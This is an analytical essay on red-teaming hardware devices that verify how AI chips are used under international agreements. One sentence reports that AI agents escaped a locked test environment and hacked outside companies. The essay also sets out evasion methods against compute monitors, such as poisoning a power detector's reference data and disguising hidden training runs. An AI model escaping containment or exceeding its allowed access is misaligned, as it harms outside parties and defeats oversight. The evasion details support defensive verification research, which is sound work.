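# Red-team trials as a readiness test for AI chip verification devices

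## Verification devices for AI chips and who would try to defeat them

Verification devices for AI chips would let one state check how another uses the processors that train and run artificial intelligence. Most exist only as prototypes or designs. Researchers propose them for international agreements that would limit AI development, reasoning that a government will not hold back its own programme unless it can see its rivals holding back theirs. A government that signed such an agreement but meant to cheat would try to defeat the devices, so one way to test them is to have a red team try first. A red team is a group hired to attack a system as a real adversary would, so that it finds the system's weaknesses before the adversary does. A red-team trial is a planned attack exercise with a stated target, budget, access, duration and rule for reporting results. If the trial were used as a readiness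 gate, a device would have to pass it before anyone mass-produced the device or relied on it in an agreement.

The first reason to require a readiness test is that the technology is young. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, outlines a plausible answer to every implementation problem it identifies, but it also reports that many of the devices do not exist yet or have never been stress-tested.

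### What the parties would have to check

In the literature, the prover is the party whose chips are being examined and who may want to cheat. The verifier is the party that checks the prover's claims and may want to steal the prover's secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that each state in a mutual agreement takes both roles at once.

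A verifier may need to check how much computing the prover has done. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers using a vast body of data, and regulators measure the computing involved in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order required reports above 10^26 until it was revoked in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) observes that both rules rely on figures that companies report themselves. A treaty between rivals could hardly rely on self-reported figures.

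The verifier may also need to know what kind of work the chips did. Running a finished model to answer requests, called inference, uses the same hardware as training, and an agreement could permit inference but cap training. Location matters too, because even a perfect record of the known chips is of little use if thousands more are in an undeclared building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals, seven of which include a register of chip locations. Four proposals include monitoring features on the chip, the same four include external devices, and three would re-run declared work.

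Verification is hard because the prover has to show that something did not happen. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe the usual approach as a kind of bookkeeping. The data centre keeps a register of everything its chips did, the verifier tests whether the entries are true, and the prover then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

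### The devices

Some commercial chips already support attestation, a signed statement by hardware about its identity or the software it is running. The manufacturer fixes a secret key in the chip. When the chip starts up, it measures the software it loads and signs the measurements with that key. Under the definition in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for facilities that hold AI models, a distant party can then check the signature without trusting the machine around the chip. Confidential computing, which builds on attestation, is a set of chip features that shield a computation from the machine's owner and attest to what is running. Cloud customers use it to keep their data from the cloud provider, and a treaty body could use it to obtain a trustworthy record of which programs ran. The same key could help establish a chip's location, because a chip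 that answers a signed challenge from a nearby server within a few thousandths of a second cannot be on another continent. All these uses depend on the key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts it can make other hardware pose as the chip.

A network tap is a device outside the chips that copies or fingerprints the data passing between them or, in some designs, between a whole data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every cable that leaves the building. The tap computes a hash of each message, a short fingerprint that nobody can in practice reproduce from different data, and the verifier receives only the hashes. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must supply the original messages to a secure facility for checking.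 If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random challenges catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, regardless of the total volume of traffic. For example, 3,200 challenges give a 96 per cent chance of exposing a prover who misreports one record in a thousand. The device is still a schematic design.

Power sensors work because every operation uses energy. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. From five seconds of signal, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models that were not in its training data. The verifier needs its own probe because the operator controls the software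 that reads the chip's built-in power counters, and could invent the numbers or replay a recording of innocent work.

Telling what kind of work ran is easier than telling how much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, granted the verifier a perfect meter that nobody can forge and asked how much hidden work it would still miss. The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where in the machine those values are stored and the supply voltage, all of which the prover controls. A cheat can run the declared work as frugally as possible while the verifier has to allow for the most wasteful honest version, and the difference pays for hidden work. The energy limit on the hidden operations *H* is

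*H* = [*D* × (*a* − *b*) + *s*] ÷ *c*

where *D* is the number of declared operations, *a* and *b* are the highest and lowest energy that one of them might take, *s* is the slack in overheads such as fans and idle chips, and *c* is the least energy a hidden operation can cost. The machine time left over sets a further cap. With values measured on Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case came to 1.16 times the machine's entire declared capacity. (The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format.) That is an upper bound and deliberately pessimistic, but a schedule built to match the expected energy still hid at least 0.41. A power meter alone, then, barely constrains the total.

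In the same analysis, the bound fell to 0.059 under the strictest set of extra conditions, which included the verifier's ability to re-run the declared work. Recomputation means re-running a sample of declared work on trusted machines to see whether the results match. It catches false entries in the register, while a sensor is meant to detect work that the register leaves out, so Baker and colleagues treat the two as halves of one method. But recomputation needs a computing cluster that both states trust with the prover's models and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

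The most ambitious design, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), seals the AI chip, its memory and a small "guarantee processor" in one enclosure. The processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can read the data passing between them. It could sign a claim such as "this model took less than the permitted amount of computing" without revealing the actual amount. If someone breaks in, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys, and it could also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the chip.

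The protection such a box needs depends on the promise it supports. A tamper-evident box is built so that interference leaves signs an inspector can find, while a tamper-resistant one makes interference difficult, whether or not it leaves signs. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider a tamper-evident box sufficient for checking past use, since nobody could open a large number of them unnoticed. A promise about future use requires more, because an owner who no longer cares about detection can cut the box open, and only a mechanism that disables the chip first will stop them.

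### Two parties with reasons to attack

Commercial chip security mostly protects a machine's owner and the owner's customers from outsiders and from one another. A verification device has to withstand tampering by the owner, who has physical possession of it for years. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its confidential computing would withstand sophisticated physical tampering, which is a reasonable limit for a cloud product but would be a serious gap in treaty verification.

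A government may also try to defeat the devices. Scher and Thiergart consider the most capable state actors, which would have physical access to the chips and would spend billions of dollars on AI and potentially billions more on evading the checks. A modest obstacle would do little to stop them, so Scher and Thiergart aim to raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. They acknowledge that weaker measures are useful in combination.

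Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers. Companies dodging a rule will mostly attack software and licence checks, while well-funded groups outside government can add selective physical attacks. States have laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing so to thousands of chips one at a time is implausible even for them. The greater danger is that a state colludes with the firms that design, make or package the chips, because a flaw planted there reaches an entire production run. To address this risk, Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway with no processor that both sides must trust, citing a survey of design and factory checks that found no single technique sufficient against a high-capability adversary. Each side can instead observe the other's components through passive optical splitters.

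Not every cheating state will go to such lengths. Ansari argues that governance hardware should be judged by whether tampering leaves evidence, as in nuclear inspections. This standard assumes a covert adversary, an attacker who cheats only if the likelihood and consequences of being caught are small enough.

The verifier may also have reason to misuse a device for spying. A device that reads everything going into and out of a rival's best AI chips would be very useful for this, so Petrie and Aarne's design goals include the absence of any backdoor for secret surveillance or control. Even a power probe raises suspicion, because, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, most earlier research on physical signals like power draw consisted of attacks. Some of these attacks recovered neural networks' architecture and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Harack and colleagues call the general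 problem the transparency–security tradeoff, in which a state fears that the openness needed to show compliance will make it less secure.

A red-team trial therefore has two targets: the truth of the device's report and the confidentiality of the data the device handles. A successful attack on either is enough to rule out a device, since a verifier will not rely on a report that the prover can falsify and a prover will not install a device that leaks. Protecting one can also make the other harder to protect, because a more detailed measurement makes cheating more difficult but can reveal more to a spy. Sometimes a less detailed measurement is enough to detect cheating. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled their probe ten million times a second, and cutting the rate 256-fold hardly hurt detection. Testing whether the slower signal also reveals less would require a separate attack.

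### Why a working device may still fail

An ordinary functional test runs known workloads past a device and counts the right answers. The score is an average over cases the tester chose, and it predicts performance in use as long as use resembles the test. A cheating prover deliberately departs from the test by searching for the case the device handles worst and using it every time. The device should therefore be judged by its lowest score across everything the prover can do, which no sample of honest workloads, however large, can estimate.

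In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier that used the chip's own counters to identify training with 98.2 per cent accuracy across nine chip models. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise workloads and retrained the classifier against them, producing 20 families of evasion. On the hardest disguised workloads of a kind the classifier had not seen, accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent. These results don't cover attacks on the counters themselves, because the researchers assumed that additional hardware would stop the chip's owner from tampering with the readings.

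Attack results can also favour the device. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a whole facility's power supply and found that it caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs. Only one of eight hiding strategies defeated it, concealing training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs disguised this way. In small-scale experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train a model equally well. A functional test could not have measured that extra computing, which is arguably more useful to a treaty negotiator than the accuracy figure.

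In all of these studies, though, the researchers attacked their own detectors with disguises they had devised themselves. Gargiulo and Kulp, who tried four, say the exercise was not comprehensive. An outside red team has no stake in the device's success and can attack the parts its designers took for granted, such as the seal, the cable or the reference data. Because a trial's budget, access and duration are stated in advance, a failure to break the device also shows how much effort from motivated attackers it withstood.

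A power probe can measure current correctly and still miss hidden training if its reference data have been falsified. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work on one chip and had it flag anything that looked different. In the laboratory it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the reference recordings come from the prover's own chips, and a prover can falsify them by training while the verifier records. Adding a minute and a half of training to about 28 minutes of clean reference data cut detection of one hidden run from 100 per cent to zero. The detector raised no alarms on permitted work and still flagged over 99 per cent of undisguised training, so a spot check using such training would have found nothing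 wrong. Kimpson also assumed that the operator could not touch the probe and did not tune the disguises to the detector, but a red team with money and time would attempt both.

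## RAND's order of work: pilot, red-team, then manufacture

Baker and colleagues suggest that researchers first build the verification devices and try them in pilot programmes, for instance with companies that volunteer or with government AI safety institutes. The devices would then undergo "world-class red teaming", either by intelligence agencies or through an international competition under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Manufacture and adoption would follow. Baker and colleagues make this suggestion tentatively, in one bullet point of advice to funders and researchers, writing that the steps "could be done in that order". The proposal is weaker than a readiness gate because it does not require a device to go back to its designers if the attackers defeat it.

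### Why attack before manufacture

The stated reason for this order is that the organisations able to attack a device as a hostile state would, or to manufacture it in bulk, have little time to spare. It makes sense to involve them only after earlier work has removed the obvious faults.

Even commercial chips get little security testing from outsiders. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to stress-test their products. Intel reported finding 21 hardware vulnerabilities in 2024, all internally, although it has had partnerships for outside review. When the RAND paper came out, Nvidia had no bug bounty programme (a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws). Companies that did have one rarely offered more than $100,000, whereas Scher and Thiergart think a state might spend billions on evasion.

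When outsiders get hold of security hardware, they often break it. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component that guards a computer's keys, despite its high security certification. One expert told Baker and colleagues that the security community had broken every hardware security module (a chip or chip region dedicated to security) it had obtained. The iPhone's record is more encouraging. Ways to bypass its start-up checks were common in the early to mid-2010s, but by 2024 the publicly known ones worked only on phones that hadn't been updated for several years.

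However, updates cannot fix every flaw. A flaw in a chip's circuits is usually permanent. Manufacturers can correct some of the firmware, the low-level software stored on the chip, but part of it is in memory that nobody can rewrite. The only remedy then is to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped roughly that many data-centre chips in 2023.

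With that much at stake, even a small chance of finding a fatal flaw justifies an expensive trial. Suppose a trial costs *T*, replacing the chips costs *R*, and the trial has a probability *p* of exposing a fatal flaw that would otherwise reach production. The trial is worth its price whenever

*p* × *R* > *T*

To break even with *R* at $120 billion, a $10 million trial needs only a one-in-12,000 chance of exposing such a flaw. This estimate leaves out the cost of waiting for the result. It also overstates the case for trialing sensors and taps outside the chip, which are cheaper to replace. But a verifier who wants small margins of error may need one for every AI chip, or millions in total.

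Money for this research was short in 2025. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants during 2024 for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), the design that seals an AI chip in a box with a guarantee processor. They expected a further $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for hardware-enabled mechanisms in general, including some unrelated to verification. Most of the problems on their list were receiving little or no work, even though hardware security is an active field. Security engineers can usually trust someone in the supply chain, but under a treaty the chip's designer, manufacturer, cloud operator and user might all be working for the same government. Several of the experts interviewed said they do not normally study this threat, so even a good commercial red team would be simulating an unfamiliar kind of attacker.

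### The FlexHEG roadmap

Petrie and Aarne published a more detailed plan in April 2025, three months before the RAND paper. It describes how outsiders, without much help from the chipmakers, could develop a working version of FlexHEG for $10 million to $100 million. The plan divides the work into four mostly independent projects, with a final stage to combine the results.

The first project is the tamper-evident enclosure. Petrie and Aarne allow 2 to 10 person-years for adapting existing methods to data-centre chips. They want operators to be able to install the result within one to three years, so the team should avoid unproven technology. It would first study how data centres protect and maintain their machines. Then it would survey seals, locks and cameras, including those used in nuclear inspections, where attackers have reportedly defeated some seals, and test the promising ones in realistic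 conditions. Maintenance is a particular worry because technicians have legitimate reasons to open a server, so someone cheating could pass off tampering as a repair.

The project is meant to produce evidence that the enclosure is secure and does not disrupt the data centre too much, "ideally with red-team testing". In the detailed description, the complete solution would also "ideally" face an external red team. The plan includes labour estimates for other tasks, such as 2 to 4 person-years to analyse existing network processors and 10 to 40 to design an open-source guarantee processor, but no separate estimate for the red-team attack on the enclosure. Because the red-team test is described only as ideal, a team that ran short of money could skip it and still claim to have finished the project.

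The timetable makes that more likely. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. An enclosure project that started when the roadmap appeared would finish between April 2026 and April 2028, which leaves little time for an attack, a redesign and a second attack. Building the guarantee processor into the AI chips would take even longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all the leading designs, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years until older chips no longer matter for the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If someone found a fatal flaw after production began, much of that wait would start again.

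Neither plan specifies what resources the attackers get or what counts as a pass. "World-class" describes the attackers' skill, but an excellent team with a month and a small laboratory is a poor substitute for a government with years and a chip factory. If the expert's remark about security modules is right, every device would fail a test that allowed no successful attacks, so the passing standard would have to be based on the cost or scale of a successful attack.

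It is also unclear who would judge the result. NIST is part of the US government, so China would have to accept a US agency's verdict in the US–China agreement that Baker and colleagues use as an example. Intelligence agencies have the skill, but also a motive to keep quiet about a flaw they could later exploit. Baker and colleagues say that institutional design was not their focus, and they leave open how much of a device's design to publish, which affects what the attackers would know at the start. These omissions are reasonable in a research agenda, but a government would need these questions answered before deciding whether to rely on a device.

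### An earlier proposal to test in stages

The idea of hardening chips before relying on them is older than either plan. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that leading chips already had many of the functions governance would require. But their makers had not designed those functions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to close the gap.

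It also proposed to begin using the technology before that work was complete. The level of protection would depend on whether the setting was minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. An early firmware version could tie a chip to the terms of its export licence, as an extra precaution in places with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper-evident hardware could follow where inspectors could visit occasionally, and the strongest protection would reduce the need for visits. The Commerce Department would grant export licences for different regions according to how secure the device was.

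Alongside this, the US cybersecurity agency would run red-team and bug bounty programmes. CNAS suggested starting with a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of AI chips already on sale, which could begin before any treaty device exists. The idea was a forerunner of the contest over mock agreements that other researchers proposed in 2026.

RAND puts the red-team attack before manufacture, whereas CNAS would test devices while they are in use and give them harder jobs as they improve. The CNAS approach suits firmware, which manufacturers can often correct after a bad result. RAND's is safer for circuits, where a bad result after manufacture may cost $120 billion.

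### If an agreement cannot wait

The main objection to a gate is that it may delay an urgent agreement. Baker and colleagues observe that the September 11 attacks and the Cuban missile crisis led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals, and suggest that a terrorist attack using AI, or a near miss, could do the same. Governments that are suddenly willing to sign may not stay willing for long. If they have to wait for a perfect device, they have no limits in the meantime, whereas a flawed device might at least catch careless cheats.

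The red-team trial need not be the slowest step. CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and the roadmap estimates one to three years. States that start late face that delay whether or not they require a trial. Requiring one adds the time to run it and, if the device fails, the time to repair the device. That could still be too long for a government hoping to sign an agreement within months.

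One reply is to use several layers of checking, so that no single device has to be perfect. Baker and colleagues describe six: security features on the chip, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Suppose that layer *i* would detect a given violation with probability *d*<sub>*i*</sub>, and that the layers fail independently. The chance that all of them miss it is

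(1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *d*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *d*<sub>*n*</sub>)

Three layers that each catch half of all violations would together miss one in eight. If a prover secretly learned to defeat one layer completely, the other two would miss one in four, which still leaves most violations caught. But the combined miss rate has to be acceptable for every kind of cheating, including a hidden data centre.

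This reply is weak because it assumes that the layers fail independently. Taps and sensors both need housings that show tampering, and both may send their data to the same trusted computers for analysis. A method for opening the housing unnoticed could defeat both layers at once. In the example, that would leave one working layer and a miss rate of one in two. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technical methods share the same infrastructure problems. Layers make it safer to rely on an imperfect device, but someone still has to find out which layers would fail together, and attacking the parts they share is a good way to do so.

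Another reply is to rely on people first. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could be unusually feasible at short notice because they need no new hardware. In a whistleblower programme, employees could see some of the claims their employer makes to the verifier, meet the verifier's staff regularly in person, and earn rewards for reporting violations. Large AI projects give a verifier many people to question. The published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini.

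These people could also help to protect the devices, because a state that wanted to plant a flaw in a chip would need engineers to design it and factory staff to produce it. One interviewee with manufacturing experience said that altering an existing chip design normally leaves a paper trail and requires several layers of approval. But a government could confine its cheating to a small group it had vetted and kept under surveillance. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of people involved, which would weaken this check over time.

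Inspectors can count chips and look for undeclared rooms, but they would struggle to find a data centre that a state had hidden well, and they cannot tell what a rack of processors is computing by watching it. Human checks seem most useful for starting an agreement quickly. They could deter large violations, which need many accomplices, while the red team tests the devices.

States could also approve a device provisionally, installing it at once but giving its reports little weight until the trial ends. This resembles CNAS's staged approach and works best for equipment that a technician can remove. Baker and colleagues expect devices outside the chip to be most useful where fairly large margins of error are acceptable, probably early in an agreement. Provisional approval makes much less sense for circuits inside millions of AI chips, because withdrawing it would mean replacing the chips.

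It also treats two kinds of failure as equally reversible. If a prover falsifies a device's reports, other evidence may reveal this later, and the verifier can stop trusting the device, but if the device leaks the prover's model, the leak can't be undone. A cautious compromise would be to test the device's confidentiality before installation and continue testing its accuracy afterwards. The approval should probably also expire on a fixed date, since governments that have built an agreement around a device will be reluctant to admit that it failed.

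### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would put a related technology into use without a red-team trial. The act would require exported AI chips to have some means of detecting whether smugglers have diverted them. It is an export-control measure and involves no treaty, but the chips would sit in foreign data centres, and some of their owners would have good reason to falsify the result.

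The political pressure comes from smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggling was taking place.

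Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to The Lobby News' tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that by 18 November the bill was under negotiation as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Negotiators expected to release the final text in December.

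Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. It also cites an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill. Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. If Foster's account is right, it counters the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it does not show that the technology has been tested, and a company may be able to build a location check that a smuggler can still fool.

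The best-known method is to time a chip's reply to a signed message from a trusted server. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds and the chip's key is still secret, the chip must be within 150 × *t* kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

Feldgoise and colleagues at the center judged five categories of location check by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and these timed messages met all four standards. They then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than the timed messages in any of them. Feldgoise nevertheless told Tavenner that the timed messages have serious limitations. Researchers would have to attack the check to measure how often a determined smuggler would defeat it, because a simulation can only use an assumed rate.

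The bill's drafters ordered the steps differently from RAND. In June 2026, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a version of the act to the defence bill. Under the amendment, the Secretary of Commerce would report on possible mechanisms within 210 days and propose regulations within 270. Within a year of enactment, exported chips would need a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether anyone has diverted them to a destination of concern. These provisions call for consultation with hardware security experts, but not for an attack trial.

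The Secretary would look more closely at tampering later, when assessing possible improvements by the end of the second year and annually for three years after that. The assessments would cover how easily attackers could defeat the protections under study and what doing so at scale would cost. A red-team trial could supply the cost figure, but the amendment does not say how to obtain it, and the first mechanisms could have been mandatory for a year by the first assessment. The regulations might also require exporters to report signs of tampering, which would provide evidence from real attacks, though only from those that somebody noticed.

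The official budget estimate does not mention trials either. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend $12 million between 2026 and 2031 to carry out the version of the bill that the House committee approved. The money would pay the equivalent of ten full-time staff to finish the regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write the reports.

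Some supporters already think the timetable is too slow. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that lawmakers extended the deadline for the first mechanisms from 180 days to a year, and calculates that improved ones might not become mandatory for about four years. Rehman also notes that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require surprise visits, so a smuggler could have time to move the evidence.

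Nvidia is introducing checks before the law requires them. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the company will make certain cloud providers outside the United States use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of its products for government audits. Huizenga's text does not direct the Secretary to mandate any location check that needs physical hardware changes. Checks introduced on those terms would have to rely on security features already in the chips, which CNAS wanted to open to public attack in 2024.

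## A prize contest in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements

The RAND paper suggested an international attack competition but did not describe one. A year later, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) sketched such a contest in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Each team would get a cluster of AI chips, and the teams would make mock agreements about how to use them. A team could then win money by breaking an agreement unnoticed or by proving that another team had broken one.

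### The employees' letter and the consortium

The proposal responded to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its abilities could then advance beyond human control. They wrote that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they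 wanted the ability to slow AI development but did not call for a pause.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives had also signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduced a count from the first evening, when the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

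Fist and colleagues published their report nine days after the letter. They found some empirical support for the claim that companies are close to automating AI research, but they thought the arguments about its dangers and about pacing were mostly qualitative, and they called the word "pacing" vague. So they looked for measures that would be worth having even if the risks turned out small. They chose better verification technology because a government that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably need to conduct large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. By what they call an optimistic estimate, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology.

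They therefore recommend an AI Verification Consortium, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, would lead jointly with industry. The consortium would decide which claims might need verifying under an agreement, and by when. It would also award grants, arrange shared hardware and run the contests. Separately, Fist and colleagues ask Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

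Philanthropists could set up the consortium without the government, but Fist and colleagues doubt that rival AI companies would then cooperate closely. They concede in a note that American leadership might make other governments trust the technology less, but they think speed matters more. Putting speed first seems reasonable for a contest meant to improve prototypes, but less so for one that decides whether a device is fit for a treaty.

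### Small prizes for well-specified problems

The consortium would run two kinds of contest. In the simpler kind, a funder specifies a problem and pays whoever solves it. Competitors receive no hardware or money in advance, so the organisers can let anyone enter.

One suggested problem is to speed up zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing anything else. The method works but needs far too much computing for the largest models. The industry-funded ZPrize competitions, which distributed more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography, are a good precedent. Fist and colleagues report average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times, and of up to 150 times in one category.

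Another suggested problem is to use power draw, temperature and similar readings to identify the kind of work a data centre is running. This may be trivial when nobody is hiding anything, so Fist and colleagues want the prize to reward resistance to tampering. But that makes the prize harder to judge. Anyone can time a cryptographic proof, but a detector's resistance to tampering can only be tested if someone supplies good attacks. Rahman and Tajdari have published their classifier and invited other researchers to defeat it, and a prize would give those researchers a reason to try.

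The organisers could also prepare the attacks in advance, as in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest in which teams compete to build detectors for lies by language models. This makes the scores easy to compare, but the attacks cannot adapt to the detectors.

### How the grand challenge would work

Fist and colleagues call their more ambitious contest an "adversarial grand challenge". The consortium would first ask AI companies and governments what kinds of agreement they might one day want. An easy mock agreement might permit inference but forbid the first, most expensive stage of training. Others might ban a particular model or any work in certain dangerous areas of virology. The hardest example would allow reinforcement learning, a form of training, only when its purpose was to make a model safer. Fist and colleagues say this agreement may be impossible to verify even in principle.

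National AI institutes, companies and others could then enter teams, each submitting a design for a verification system. A panel of judges and expert evaluators would review the written designs for weaknesses and admit the best ones. This review would save money, and it could also consider attacks that contestants are unlikely to carry out, such as blackmailing an employee or planting a backdoor in the hardware.

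Each successful team would get a cluster drawing less than one megawatt, on which it would run real AI work. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, one megawatt would power roughly 700 chips. At the RAND paper's price of $30,000 each, they would cost about $21 million. Five teams with clusters near the limit would need over $100 million in chips, which explains why the organisers would admit only a handful of teams and ask industry to contribute hardware. Some contributors might also enter teams. The federal law on prize competitions forbids an agency to give a company special consideration in return for a donation, so the judges would have to keep a company's role as donor separate from its role as contestant.

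Fist and colleagues estimate that a single leading AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and a rack-scale system more than $3 million. They think an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions. The consortium would first set up such hardware as shared testbeds, where engineers could tamper with devices and break them. It could later reuse the testbeds in the contest.

Early work on sensors can cost much less. Rahman's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* lists parts totalling about $13,000 for a small test bench, including six consumer graphics cards and sensors for heat, sound, magnetic fields and current. Such a bench can show whether external sensors still detect training when the chip's own counters give false readings, but it cannot reproduce the traffic or maintenance of a large cluster.

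Once the clusters are running, the teams would work through a series of mock agreements. Each team would have full access to its own cluster and could let outsiders in. It would have a budget for developing verification devices and could install them freely on its own machines, but would need another team's consent to install them on that team's machines. A team that plans to cheat will want weak devices on its own cluster and strong ones everywhere else, as a state would, so the teams would have to negotiate over the devices as well as the agreements' limits.

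The proposal gives the least detail on the rules that matter most to the players. Fist and colleagues do not say how large the prizes would be, how long a round would last or what would count as proof, and they propose no penalty for accusing an honest team.

### An invented round

The numbers in this example are invented. Teams A and B agree to run only inference for two weeks, and B monitors A's cluster. Hiding a training run would cost A $30,000 to prepare. B's device raises an alarm 60 per cent of the time if A cheats and 10 per cent of the time if A complies. The judges know whether A is cheating because A has given them a sealed plan.

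An undetected cheat wins A $100,000, and a cheat that B exposes wins A nothing. B receives $50,000 for a correct accusation and pays a fine for a false one. B initially thinks A is as likely to cheat as to comply. It should make an accusation when

*q* × *R* > (1 − *q*) × *F*

where *q* is the probability that A cheated, *R* is the reward for a correct accusation and *F* is the fine for a false one. After an alarm, *q* is 6 in 7. Without one, it is still 4 in 13, because the device misses many cheats. The size of the fine changes what both teams do:

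| Fine for a false accusation | When B accuses A | A's expected result if it cheats | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Always | −$30,000 | Comply |
| $60,000 | Only after an alarm | +$10,000 | Cheat, with a good disguise |
| $400,000 | Never | +$70,000 | Cheat, even without a disguise |

Only the middle fine gives A a reason to defeat the device and B a reason to act on its alarms. With no fine, B loses nothing by accusing A every time, so the device doesn't affect the outcome and A has no reason to attack it. With a very large fine, B ignores even a genuine alarm, so A can win without hiding its cheating.

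It also gives A a reason to comply some of the time. If B believed that A cheated in more than about 73 per cent of rounds, B would do best to accuse A even when the device raised no alarm, and A would no longer gain from cheating. The rounds in which A complies are also the only ones in which the organisers can count false alarms.

The prize for undetected cheating has to grow as the device improves. If B accuses A only after an alarm, an attack is worth attempting when

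*U* > *K* ÷ (1 − *d*)

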